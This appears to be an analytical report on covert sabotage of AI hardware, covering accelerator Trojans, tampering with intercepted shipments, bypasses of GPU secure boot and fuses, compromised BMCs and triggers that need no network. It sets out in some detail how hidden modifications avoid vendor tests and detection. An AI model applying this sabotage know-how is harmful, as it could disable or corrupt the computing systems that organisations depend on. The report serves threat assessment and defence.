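The experiment also showed that differences between chips are a practical problem for attackers. The ten chips that the team measured needed different numbers of switching events to fill the capacitor, and one version of the trigger could not be set off on two of them at the slowest switching rate. Yang and colleagues argued, mostly from the circuit's size and simulated power use, that known detection methods would miss it. Other researchers have since manufactured a processor that monitors sensitive wires and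 raises an alarm if one switches abnormally often.

### Trojans in AI accelerators

More recent work attacks the chips that run neural networks. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split the attack between an image-recognition model and the accelerator that runs it. They slightly altered the model so that one to three of its neurons (the small calculations that make up a neural network) gave unusually high values whenever a small square appeared in the image. The altered model still identified the image correctly. A Trojan in the accelerator checked those neurons and, when their values were high enough, raised the score of the answer the attacker wanted.

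They tested the attack on three well-known types of model (LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18), using images of handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. With one altered neuron, the attack worked on every image that contained the square. With three altered neurons in different parts of the model, which would be harder for a defender to find, it worked on 93 to 100% of those images. The models' accuracy on normal images fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. The models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of the images with the square when the malicious hardware was absent.

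HAMLOCK's overhead varied a lot between accelerator designs, and the often-quoted 0.01% is the lowest figure. The Trojan added up to 0.10% to the accelerator's area and up to 3.39% to its power use. The circuit was nearly the same each time, but it used a larger share of the power in the VGG-16 accelerator because that design consumed less than a milliwatt in total, compared with 187 milliwatts for the ResNet-18 design. All these figures are estimates from chip-design software for 45-nanometre technology, as the team did not have a chip made.

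Amgain and colleagues tried several defences that look for hidden triggers in AI models. Two that examine the model itself, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, never flagged the altered model. Two others, which look for suspicious images, did about as well as guessing, although they easily caught an older attack that keeps the whole mechanism inside the model. These defences had little to find because the altered model doesn't make the mistake by itself. Two more defences, which examined the complete system's answers with the Trojan active, also mostly failed.

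These tests support the claim that someone who checks only the model would miss the attack. Amgain and colleagues also call the Trojan undetectable, but the tests don't support that because nobody tried to detect the circuit. The team considered hardware tests but left them out as impractical.

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) targeted the software that designs an accelerator. FINN is an open-source tool that turns a trained neural network into a circuit for an FPGA. The team altered FINN so that it inserted a Trojan while generating the circuit, leaving the user's model unchanged. The Trojan counted the images the accelerator processed and changed the scores the accelerator uses to pick an answer. The team ran it on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board, with two simple networks, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one for small photographs (CIFAR-10).

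| What the Trojan did | When | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaltered accelerator) | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Forced one particular answer | Every fifth image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Forced one particular answer | From the fifth image onwards | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swapped the scores of two answers | Every fifth image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swapped the scores of two answers | From the fifth image onwards | 74.74% | 68.97% |
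| Lowered the score of one answer | Every fifth image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lowered the score of one answer | From the fifth image onwards | 84.33% | 78.84% |

Both networks choose between ten answers, so they would get an accuracy of about 10% by always giving the same one. An owner would notice accuracy that low immediately. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would prefer something like the smallest change, which lowered the photograph network's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Ahmed and colleagues add that the attacker could set the counter much higher to keep the Trojan inactive for longer.

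FINN's own checks missed all six versions because they test the circuit with a single input and reset it each time, so the count never reached five. The team did not try any tool designed to find Trojans. The Trojan was fairly large for such a small accelerator, using up to 6.71% more of the FPGA's basic logic units in the digit network and up to 2.50% more in the photograph network. Power use barely changed, and the accelerator processed at most 3.5% fewer images per second.

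An earlier experiment, which Ahmed and colleagues cite, came closer to a commercial product. Warnecke and colleagues (2024) put a Trojan into an accelerator design that AMD Xilinx supplies for its FPGAs. The Trojan interfered with certain parts of the model as the accelerator loaded them, causing wrong answers, and enlarged the circuit by only 0.24%. Ahmed and colleagues also cite attacks on accelerators for transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

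### Would this work on a commercial GPU?

Hiding a Trojan should be easier on a GPU because the chip is so large. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die of about 814 square millimetres. HAMLOCK's larger circuit covers about 100 square micrometres, roughly one eight-millionth of that area, and would be smaller still if made with the H100's newer manufacturing technology. Measuring the chip's total power or area would have almost no chance of revealing it.

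Adding the circuit in the right place would be much harder. In these experiments the researchers could read the design they attacked, and Yang and colleagues also chose their processor and produced its layout. They think a foundry worker could recover enough of the design from the layout alone, using the industry's existing layout-checking software, and that a public specification would help. A GPU's foundry has engineers who could study its layout, but the chip would be far bigger and less familiar to them than the OR1200 was to the researchers.

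The attacks on AI accelerators also depend on features that GPUs lack. FINN builds a circuit for one particular network, so the Trojan can sit permanently where the final scores come out. A GPU has no fixed place for those scores, because it runs whatever model its owner loads and spreads the work over thousands of arithmetic units. Amgain and colleagues explicitly exclude commercial GPUs. They suggest that, on a general-purpose accelerator, an attacker who also controlled the vendor's software could route the altered neurons to the malicious part of the chip, but they did not test this.

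HAMLOCK also requires access to the model. If an organisation trains its own model behind an air gap, an outside chip maker can't alter the model's neurons. An organisation that imports a ready-made model is more exposed, because the same attacker might tamper with both the model and the chip.

The payloads that King and Yang used seem more likely to work on a GPU, since they don't depend on which program is running. A GPU also has rules that keep one program out of another's memory, and a small circuit could in principle disable them. This is an inference from experiments on simple processors, and nobody appears to have tried it on a GPU.

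The Trojan would then have to survive the maker's testing. Vendors test each die and switch off faulty sections, and the H100 ships with at most 132 of its 144 main processing units active. If an attacker altered only one unit, that unit might be switched off in some chips. Altering all of them would make the Trojan more reliable but leave more copies for an inspector to find.

An attacker at the foundry also can't easily choose which buyer gets the altered chips. The foundry uses one set of masks to make many chips, so a change to the masks affects all of them, including chips that go to the attacker's own country or to laboratories that might take one apart. The trigger would have to detect the target, as Stuxnet did, and stay inactive everywhere else.

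The vendor would have fewer of these problems because it has the full design, controls the testing and often knows its large customers. That is partly why Chinese regulators' suspicions about Nvidia's H20 chip concerned the company and the US government rather than a rogue foundry worker. A vendor also has the most to lose if a customer finds a deliberate backdoor, which gives it a reason not to add one but doesn't make adding one technically harder.

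There is little evidence from real chips. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice. Amgain and colleagues cite two cases as documented backdoors in silicon, but neither is a clear example of someone secretly adding a circuit. In the first, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported in 2012 that a military-grade FPGA had a hidden access function. The manufacturer denied that it was a backdoor, and it may have been a leftover test feature. In the second, researchers defeated a security module in Cisco equipment by exploiting a weakness in the module's design. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks have not been widely observed on AI accelerators.

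The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that hardware Trojans are rare. Few buyers take chips apart, and a government that found a Trojan in its own equipment might keep quiet about it.

### Tampering after the chip is made

An attacker who waits until the chip is finished avoids most of these difficulties, because they can limit the change to the machine going to the target.

King and colleagues describe how Soviet agents intercepted typewriters, which had no network connection, on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and modified them to copy whatever the staff typed. In 1984, US investigators found the added devices inside IBM electric typewriters and established that they sent out the keystrokes by radio. The agents did not need to alter a chip's design because they added parts to a finished product.

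There is also good evidence that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has intercepted computer equipment. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from June 2010 that Edward Snowden had leaked. It describes how staff diverted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on to the buyer. A photograph shows people opening a Cisco box. Cisco said it had not cooperated, and its chief executive complained to President Obama.

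Some of these implants may have been altered firmware rather than added circuits. An NSA catalogue that Der Spiegel published in December 2013 lists both kinds, including a hardware implant for a line of Dell servers. Nothing in either document concerns GPUs. But AI servers are shipped in boxes just as routers are, and they have many more components that someone could swap or modify.

Greenwald's document also reports that one implant contacted the NSA's servers several months after delivery. An air gap would have blocked that connection unless the implant had its own radio.

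Products can also leave the factory with malicious software by accident or through a supplier. King and colleagues cite iPods that Apple shipped with a Windows virus in 2006 and external hard drives that Seagate sold in Taiwan with a program that sent out personal data. Neither case involved altered circuits, but both show that ordinary factory checks can miss something harmful.

The most famous allegation of added hardware remains unconfirmed. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* claimed that Chinese operatives had arranged for subcontractors' factories in China to add a tiny chip to server motherboards sold by Supermicro, a Californian company that now also sells GPU servers. Bloomberg cited unnamed officials and company insiders, and reported that the altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The chip was supposedly connected to the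 baseboard management controller (BMC), so it could contact outside computers and help attackers alter the operating system.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside firm had examined samples of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

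Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. That counts against Bloomberg's account, because thousands of them would presumably have been in circulation, and an independent laboratory could have examined one without secret design files. Such an attack could still be possible. A small part on the motherboard would be far easier to add than a circuit inside a GPU, and the BMC would be a sensible place to connect it. But the chip that Bloomberg described needed instructions from outside computers, which an air gap would have blocked.

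## Can a GPU's firmware be replaced or altered?

Changing firmware is much cheaper than changing a circuit, and an attacker can do it to a single machine after it has left the factory. The main obstacle is that Nvidia designs its GPUs to run only firmware with Nvidia's digital signature. In 2026 researchers and hobbyists still got their own code running on several older generations of Nvidia GPUs, and used it to make their cards faster. Nobody appears to have publicly done the same on an H100 or a newer data-centre GPU, or to have found malicious firmware on a GPU in use. The evidence is stronger for other parts of a computer, because attackers have altered the firmware of server management controllers and developed malware that rewrites hard drive firmware.

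### How secure boot works on a data-centre GPU

In secure boot, a device checks its firmware's digital signature at start-up and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The vendor creates two matching keys. It signs each firmware file with the private key, which it keeps secret, and the device checks the signature with the public key. If someone changes even one bit of the file, the signature no longer matches. The public key can't create signatures, so an attacker who reads it still can't sign altered firmware.

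The first signature check has to rely on something an attacker can't rewrite, called the root of trust. It consists of the circuit, keys and first code on which all later checks depend. The manufacturer builds the first code permanently into the silicon, as a boot ROM. It may store the public key there too, or burn a hash of the key (a short fingerprint calculated from it) into one-time fuses. If it uses fuses, the full key arrives with the firmware, and the chip accepts the key only if its hash matches the one in the fuses. Nvidia documents the fuse method for its Jetson modules, small computers for robots and cameras. It has published much less about where its data-centre GPUs keep their keys.

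The most detailed public description of the later steps covers Ampere, the generation before the H100's, which includes the A100. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* explains that the GPU's small controllers, called Falcons, run code at three levels of privilege. Code at the top level, "heavy secure", can reach almost everything on the chip, and the controller's hardware checks its signature before running it. Heavy-secure code then checks the less privileged firmware and starts it on the other controllers. An Ampere GPU starts in roughly this order:

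1. A signed program called FWSEC, which sits in flash memory with the VBIOS, runs after the GPU resets. It checks and loads firmware for other controllers, such as the one that manages power.
2. When the host's driver starts, it gives a second signed program, the Booter, to the SEC2 controller. SEC2's boot ROM checks it.
3. The Booter checks the main firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP) and starts it.

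The H100 follows the same principle, but the Foundation Security Processor makes the first check on the GSP's firmware. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 boards also have separate security chips, which Nvidia calls external roots of trust, to check firmware in flash memory. No existing computer could forge one of these firmware signatures by trial and error. The ones on FWSEC are 384 bytes long, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*.

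Nvidia has a lot of firmware to protect. According to its speakers' abstract for the DEF CON talk *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025), the company began replacing its Falcon controllers with a newer type in 2016, and each chipset now contains 10 to 40 of these small processor cores. Nobody else uses the design, so Nvidia had to create its own secure boot for it. That probably makes the firmware harder for an attacker to understand, but it also means that fewer outsiders have looked for mistakes in it.

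A signature shows only that someone with the private key approved a file, not that the file is harmless or free of errors. The protection can fail in four main ways, and none of them inherently needs a network.

| What goes wrong | What the attacker needs | Must they handle the GPU? | Publicly known on a GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker or an insider signs malicious firmware | Influence over the code or the signing process | No | No |
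| Someone steals a signing key | The private key and a way to install the file | No | No |
| The check, or the signed firmware itself, has a flaw | Usually administrator control of the host | No | Yes, on older Nvidia GPUs |
| Someone disturbs the chip electrically as it starts | The board, tools and time | Yes | Partly, on the chip used in the A100 |

In the first three cases, the attacker still has to get a file onto the machine, and on an isolated network the owner's administrators may carry it in with a routine update.

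### When the maker signs the malicious firmware

A GPU has no defence against malicious firmware that its maker has properly signed, because it would accept the file as genuine. A government could order the company to write such firmware, an employee could secretly add a few lines, or an intruder could alter the source code before the company signs it. The owner could not detect the malicious code by checking the signature, because the signature would be valid. No such attack on a GPU has been confirmed.

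Official updates for other equipment have contained backdoors. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls. One change let anyone who knew a hidden password log in as an administrator, and another could help an eavesdropper decrypt private connections. Both were in Juniper's official releases, some of which dated from 2012, so customers had installed them as ordinary updates. Juniper did not identify who had added the code.

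A maker can build a GPU that detects one type of calculation and slows only that, without any outside instructions. Nvidia's RTX 3060, a gaming card released in February 2021, could detect when its owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and would roughly halve the mining speed. Nvidia promoted this limit alongside a separate line of cards for miners, according to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*. Because Nvidia had told buyers about the limit, it was neither a backdoor nor sabotage. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed it.

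### Stolen signing keys

Someone who steals a manufacturer's private signing key can sign their own firmware, and the manufacturer's devices will accept it as genuine. Stuxnet's developers did this with Windows drivers, using keys stolen from Realtek and JMicron.

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and later published some of the data it stole, including two certificates for signing Windows software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware. The certificates could make a malicious file on the host look like an Nvidia driver, but they were not the keys that sign GPU firmware. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen those keys.

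Firmware keys for ordinary computers have leaked several times. In 2023 a ransomware group published data from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards, including private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking the firmware that starts a computer. The keys covered more than 100 MSI products. Slides from the security conference RSAC (2025) explain why computers remain vulnerable years after such a leak. In Boot Guard, a module signed by Intel checks a file called the key manifest, which is used to check a policy file, which is used to check the first part of the firmware. A hash in the hardware's fuses determines which key manifest is valid. The fuses stop an attacker from substituting a new key, but they also stop the manufacturer from replacing a stolen one.

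The same slides cover PKfail, a 2024 case in which computer manufacturers caused much of the problem. Hundreds of computer models, including some servers, had shipped with a test key as the master key for secure boot. The firmware supplier had labelled the key untrusted and expected manufacturers to replace it, but many never did. The private half of the key had already leaked in a public code repository. An attacker with the private key and administrator access to one of these machines could make secure boot accept malicious software.

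A leaked GPU firmware key could be at least as serious, since a single key may cover every chip of a given type. Nvidia could recover better if the chips have spare keys to switch to, but it has not published enough to show whether they do.

In late 2026 a ransomware group called INC Ransom claimed to have stolen about 650 gigabytes of Nvidia's data. It published 25 screenshots, some of them of documents marked confidential, but Nvidia had not confirmed the breach when Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* reported the claim. The group's list of what it says it took includes firmware and debugging material for BMCs, for the code that starts the host, and for small programmable chips on the boards, but doesn't mention signing keys.

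The screenshots suggest that the group has some internal documents, but they don't show where it got them. A researcher at Cybernews noticed references to Ingrasys, one of Nvidia's suppliers. Even if the whole claim is true, firmware files without the keys would not let anyone sign a replacement, though the files could help someone search for flaws.

### Flaws in the check

A flaw in the signature check can let an attacker install altered firmware without the signing key. In February 2025, for example, Google's security researchers announced that they could make AMD CPUs accept microcode that AMD had never signed. Microcode is software inside a processor that defines how some of its instructions work, and AMD distributes updates to it much as Nvidia distributes firmware. The flaw affected several generations of AMD's desktop and server CPUs but not its GPUs.

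AMD's processors used a hash to check that the public key in an update was AMD's. The hashing method is safe for this purpose only if one of its inputs stays secret, but AMD had used an example value printed in a US government standard. Google's researchers could therefore create a key pair whose public key had the same hash as AMD's. To demonstrate the attack, they changed the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returned 4. A processor altered in this way would create encryption keys that anyone could guess.

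An attacker needs administrator control of the computer to load altered microcode, which disappears when the processor restarts. AMD sent computer manufacturers a fix for the flaw in December 2024. Some GPU servers use AMD host processors, so the flaw could affect the computer that controls the GPUs, but not the GPUs' own signature checks.

Nvidia's problem in 2026 was a flaw in the Booter, a program Nvidia had signed, rather than in the signature check, which worked as intended. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* explains that the Booter could accept more data than it had set aside space for. The excess overwrote nearby memory, which let an attacker run their own code at the heavy-secure level. People found the mistake after Nvidia published a debugging version of the Booter encrypted with a publicly known test key. In a June 2026 paper, Jon Pry, a researcher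 at Arizona State University, described the flaw and a way to defeat the safeguard meant to catch this kind of error.

Pry found it on the CMP 170HX, a card that Nvidia sold for cryptocurrency mining from 2021. The card has the same GA100 die as the A100, but Nvidia had switched off much of the memory and some of the processing units. Other people used the discovery to write a free program that switches them back on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*, the program could raise an 8-gigabyte card's memory to 64 gigabytes without physical changes, although users had confirmed only 40 gigabytes at the time.

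By October 2026 hobbyists were using the same flaw on gaming cards from three generations. Nvidia limits these cards to half speed for a type of arithmetic common in AI. Two settings control the limit, and the host's driver can't normally change them. The developer of one of the hobbyists' tools wrote on the forum Hacker News that it "just flips the 2 bits". Changing the settings raised an RTX 4090's peak rate from 165.6 to 331.6 trillion operations a second, though real programs gained much less.

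None of these projects installed a backdoor. Still, the flaw gives the same level of access that a saboteur would want. If a change to two settings can double a GPU's speed at some calculations, malicious code with that access could presumably halve it again or interfere with the GPU in other ways. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that, and several things limit the risk to data centres:

- The attacker needs deep control of the host, because the published tools work by replacing or adding to the software that starts the GPU.
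- The tools reset the card and apply the change before Nvidia's driver loads, so it probably has to be made again at every start.
- The same developer described the H100's generation and the one after it as "out of scope for this approach".

The A100 deserves more caution because many are still in use and it shares a die with the mining card. However, the published tests were on the mining card and don't establish that the method works on an A100.

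Even if the vendor released a corrected Booter, an attacker who controls the host might still be able to load the old one, because its signature remains valid. Chips can prevent this by recording a minimum version number in their fuses and refusing anything older, but the vendor has to raise that number on GPUs it has already sold. An air-gapped site that installs updates late would stay exposed for longer.

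Newer designs have flaws too. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia jointly developed for data-centre chips. *Mjolnir* (2026), which used AI agents to search for flaws in root-of-trust code, lists five that received public identifiers and 22 more that the developers fixed without one. One of the five could let an attacker bypass secure boot during an update. The firmware was in memory outside Caliptra during the check, so something else on the chip could change it after the check but before it ran. The flaw's official severity was only medium. Because the code is open, outsiders could find these mistakes and the developers could fix them, which is harder with Nvidia's private designs.

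Signature checks can also leave some signals unprotected. In the H100's confidential-computing mode, the SEC2 controller checks signatures on the commands that wipe the GPU's memory, but Gu and colleagues found that the signals reporting that the wipe has finished are not protected this way. Someone who controlled the host could tamper with those signals, possibly making it seem that the GPU had erased data that was still there.

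### Disturbing the chip as it starts

Someone with physical access to the GPU can attack the firmware signature check electrically. In voltage fault injection, also called glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply at a chosen moment so that it skips an instruction or misreads a value. If this happens during a security check, the chip may continue as if the check had passed. The attack needs no network connection or signing key, but the attacker has to open the machine and connect equipment to the board.

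*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes how the technique defeated secure boot on Nvidia's Tegra X2. This chip combines a processor and a small GPU, and has been used in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. Nvidia had used a hidden start-up program on the chip for testing, then disabled it with fuses before sale. By glitching the chip, the team switched the program back on and ran their own code with the highest privileges. They also extracted keys for decrypting later firmware.

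The researchers who glitched the Tegra X2 warned that someone could leave a small device on the board to repeat the glitch each time the system starts. This would matter more to the owner of an air-gapped GPU than a single laboratory attack, because someone who intercepted a shipment could install the device and never return. The Tegra X2 is much simpler than an H100, though, and nobody appears to have shown such an implant on a data-centre GPU.

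In November 2026 a researcher known as Kate published a glitching attack on the GA100 die. It targeted the fuse controller, the circuit that reads the chip's one-time fuses and can burn new ones. The GA100's 16,384 fuses record, among other things, which processing units and memory stacks are switched on. Nvidia locks the controller so that owners can read the fuses but not burn more. Kate attached a small circuit board to a CMP 170HX, disturbed the GPU's power supply during start-up and found that the lock no longer worked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had designed the circuit board for her.

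She used this to switch on memory and processing units that Nvidia had disabled. Nine of her ten cards reached 80 gigabytes of working memory, and the tenth reached 64. The unlocked cards had 120 to 126 active processing units, compared with 108 on a retail A100. They were about 20% faster than an A100 in one benchmark, which did not test the circuits that do most AI work.

Press reports disagree about how complete the result was. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* described her best card as running with the full feature set. TechRadar reported that the fast links between GPUs did not fully work, and that she had listed as untested both memory error correction and the feature that divides a GPU between several users. TechRadar's more cautious account is probably more accurate, because it gives the details item by item.

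Kate's attack unlocked capacity and did not install a backdoor or replace any firmware, but what it showed about the GA100's fuses matters for security. A blown fuse can't be restored, so a well-designed chip should only become more restricted as more fuses are blown. Kate found that on the GA100 an operator can "relax restrictions by blowing more fuses". Chips often use fuses for security settings too, such as whether a debugging mode is available. An attacker who could blow those fuses might be able to weaken secure boot permanently, but that is an inference. They could not easily replace a hash of Nvidia's key with a hash of their own key, because each bit can be changed in only one direction.

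The attack is also slow. According to TechRadar, each card took one to 48 hours and needed individual tuning, and mistakes could not be undone. That would be impractical for thousands of GPUs but possible for a few intercepted on their way to a buyer. Kate told Nvidia about the flaw and published after another researcher had found it independently. Nvidia had not commented publicly, and it can do little about GPUs it has already sold because the flaw is in the silicon.

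Attackers can sometimes access fuses without touching the board. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) examined AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, whose fuses hold a secret from which the processor derives the key that signs its attestation reports (signed statements of which firmware it is running). The boot ROM reads the secret and then successfully blocks further reads until the processor is powered off and on again. But the firmware that runs next could still write to the same fuses, and the paper describes how an attacker could use this to work out the secret. Anyone with the secret could forge reports that the processor was running up-to-date firmware. This is another CPU case, but the chip's fuses, like the GA100's, were better protected against reading than against writing.

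### Why the baseboard management controller matters

An attacker who takes over the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) may not need to alter the GPU's own firmware. The BMC keeps running while the host is off, and it can cut the server's power or install firmware on the GPUs.

If an attacker controls the baseboard management controller (BMC), the GPU's signature checks should still stop them from installing unsigned GPU firmware. But they could cut the power during an important calculation, block security updates, or report a false firmware version. They might also install an older signed version with a known flaw, if the GPU accepts older versions. These risks are inferred from what a BMC can do, and nobody has publicly reported an attack on GPUs through one.

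Serious flaws have been found in the BMC firmware of products that are common in data centres. In July 2024 Supermicro disclosed one that could let someone on the management network take control of a BMC without a password. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed another in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. It let an attacker bypass the login remotely and scored the maximum 10 for severity. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*, an article mainly about attacks that flip bits in a GPU's memory, describes MegaRAC as widely used in data centres and probably present in AI infrastructure. Eclypsium sells protection against such flaws, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws known to be exploited by attackers, the first BMC flaw on that list.

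Two more flaws in Supermicro's BMCs followed in September 2025. Both were in the signature check on BMC firmware, and they let someone who already had administrator access to the BMC install a malicious version. One bypassed the fix for an earlier flaw that Nvidia's security researchers had reported.

Malicious BMC firmware survives when the owner wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that this could be a problem for rented servers. Its researchers rented one from IBM's cloud service, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware and returned it. When they rented the same machine again, the change was still there. An organisation that buys used GPU servers for an isolated network faces a similar risk, because the servers come with the previous owner's BMC firmware.

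In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported a real attack in which malicious firmware in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. When an administrator tried to install a clean version, the malware blocked the update and displayed a message saying the update had succeeded. Like Stuxnet, it gave operators false information about their equipment. Amnpardaz did not establish who was behind it.

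### Hard-drive firmware and the Equation Group

The best-known evidence that state attackers develop malicious device firmware concerns hard drives. In February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a hacking group it called the Equation Group, which had been active since at least 2001. The group had a module that could rewrite the firmware of drives from about a dozen brands, including Seagate, Western Digital, Toshiba and Samsung. The new firmware could reinfect a computer after its owner had erased the drive and reinstalled the operating system. It could also create a storage area that ordinary software could not detect.

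Kaspersky found the module on very few computers and concluded that the Equation Group kept it for its most valuable targets. Kaspersky did not name a country, but it connected the group to Stuxnet's developers because one of the group's worms had exploited two of the same Windows flaws before Stuxnet did. Reuters reported that a former NSA employee had confirmed Kaspersky's analysis, and most experts believe the group belonged to the NSA.

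Kaspersky's researchers thought the group must have had the manufacturers' source code, because public information would not have been enough. They may be right, given how many brands the module covered, but a single model can be backdoored without inside information. In 2013, Jonas Zaddach and other academic researchers built a backdoor into the firmware of a commercial hard drive by studying the drive itself.

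A GPU would be a harder target than those drives, many of which accepted new firmware without a strong signature check and kept it permanently. A GPU receives much of its firmware from the driver at each start, so a change to that part would disappear unless the attacker had also altered the host. Lasting changes would have to be in the board's flash memory, where Nvidia's start-up programs are signed. But a GPU server also has solid-state drives with rewritable firmware, and a drive that altered the driver's files as the host read them could interfere with the GPUs indirectly. The GPU would still reject altered firmware that lacked a valid signature, but the driver runs on the host and depends on the host's own checks.

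## How could a hidden modification be set off without a signal from the internet?

A hidden modification can respond to anything the chip can count, read or sense, so it doesn't need a network signal. It could activate after a certain time, or when a particular number arrives in an ordinary file. Researchers have built both kinds of trigger into laboratory chips. Firmware has also shut down trains and disk drives that were in use under similar conditions, though in the drives this was due to a mistake. Nobody appears to have found such a trigger in a GPU.

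Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan, who studied hardware backdoors at Columbia University, pointed out that a digital circuit can change state only when time passes or data arrives. They divided digital triggers into those that wait for a period of time, those that wait for one value, and those that wait for several values in a particular order. Physical triggers such as heat fall outside this scheme because they act on the transistors directly. The table also lists recognised targets and missing renewals separately because, although a circuit would detect both through time and data, the attacker needs different knowledge for each.

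| Trigger | What the attacker must know in advance | What the owner could do | Would ordinary testing set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time or number of operations | How long tests last, and how long the chip runs between restarts | Cut the power regularly | Very unlikely if the count is large |
| Gradual wear | How heavily the owner will use the chip | Watch for rising error rates | No, unless testers speed up ageing |
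| A value or sequence in the data | What the data looks like when it reaches the altered circuit | Convert or reorder the data first | Almost never if the pattern is long |
| A recognised workload or environment | What sets the target apart from other customers | Test with the real workload | Only if the tests resemble the target's work |
| Heat or another physical condition | The conditions in both the test laboratory and the data centre | Control cooling and access to the room | Possibly, if testers stress the chip |
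| A renewal that does not arrive | How often renewals reach the machine | Withhold renewals from a test machine | Only if the test outlasts the renewal period |

### Time and operation counts

The simplest trigger is a counter that goes up by one every clock cycle and sets off the modification when it reaches its maximum. A 56-bit counter has about 72 quadrillion (2^56) possible values. On a GPU running at 1.5 gigahertz (1.5 billion cycles a second), it would reach its maximum after about 48 million seconds, or 556 days. Each extra bit doubles the wait, so a 57-bit counter would take just over three years.

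An attacker could set a hidden counter to release the payload only after testing is over. Engineers simulate a design before manufacture, but simulations run far more slowly than real chips. A single simulated test might cover 10 million cycles, which the finished GPU would run in about 7 milliseconds. An owner's acceptance tests run at full speed but usually last only days or weeks. The counter could also count operations instead of cycles, as the FINN-Tro Trojan counted images, so that it would not advance while the GPU was idle.

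An accidental fault in some solid-state drives shows that both a manufacturer and its customers can miss a time-based trigger in firmware. According to the server manufacturer HPE, the drives' firmware made them fail after 32,768 hours of operation (3 years, 270 days and 8 hours). That number is 2 to the power 15, which suggests that a counter exceeded its maximum value. Restarting the drives would not have prevented the failure, because the firmware counted their total hours in use. Drives installed on the same day and left running would have failed at about the same time.

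Some operators of Nvidia's B200 servers have reported that jobs began to fail after the servers had been running for 66 days and 12 hours, and worked again after a restart. The report is unconfirmed, and the fault sounds like an ordinary bug.

Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed that chip designers use regular power resets to defeat timers. If a circuit has behaved correctly for a certain number of cycles in testing, the chip switches it off and on again before it reaches that number, which wipes any hidden count. Before each reset, the circuit copies the results it still needs to another location. The owner of a finished GPU can't add this feature but can get a similar effect by shutting the server down regularly. With a shutdown every 30 days, the 56-bit counter would never get much more than 5% of the way through its count.

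A reset doesn't help if the modification keeps its count in permanent memory. Waksman and Sethumadhavan thought this impractical for most circuits, except those that already contain such memory, because adding it requires a different manufacturing process and many people would notice. A GPU board has flash memory, so altered firmware could presumably store a count there without any new circuit. The firmware could also read the date from the host's clock. An owner could look for a date trigger by setting the clock forward on a test server, but this would not affect a counter inside the chip.

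Wear from normal use can also set off a hidden modification. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack by a malicious foundry or supplier of circuit blocks that adds no trigger circuit. An adder gives the same answer when its inputs are reordered, so the attacker can swap the wires leading into it without changing any results. The swap changes which transistors spend the most time under electrical stress, and those transistors slow down faster than the rest. After enough use, they can no longer keep up with the chip's clock, and the multiplier that contains them starts to make mistakes.

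In Heidary and Joardar's simulations, AI models lost up to 64% of their accuracy after four years. The average loss was 51% for convolutional networks, which mostly process images, but only 14% for transformers. The simulated accelerator was a systolic array, the grid of multipliers that Google uses in its AI chips. The researchers expect the attack to work on GPUs too, but they didn't test one.

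Restarting a worn chip would probably not repair it. A new chip would pass the maker's final tests, though tests that deliberately age a few samples with heat and high voltage might reveal the problem. The attacker could not set the date of failure, because a heavily used GPU would fail earlier than an idle one.

### Values and sequences in the data

A data trigger compares the numbers passing through the chip with a hidden pattern. Suppose that about 670 altered circuits in a GPU each check one 64-bit number per cycle, for a total of roughly a trillion comparisons a second. If the numbers were random, one would match by chance about every 213 days, so a two-week test of one GPU would have roughly a 6% chance of setting off the trigger by accident. An attacker with one target might accept that risk, but a customer with 1,000 altered GPUs would have an accidental match about every five hours.

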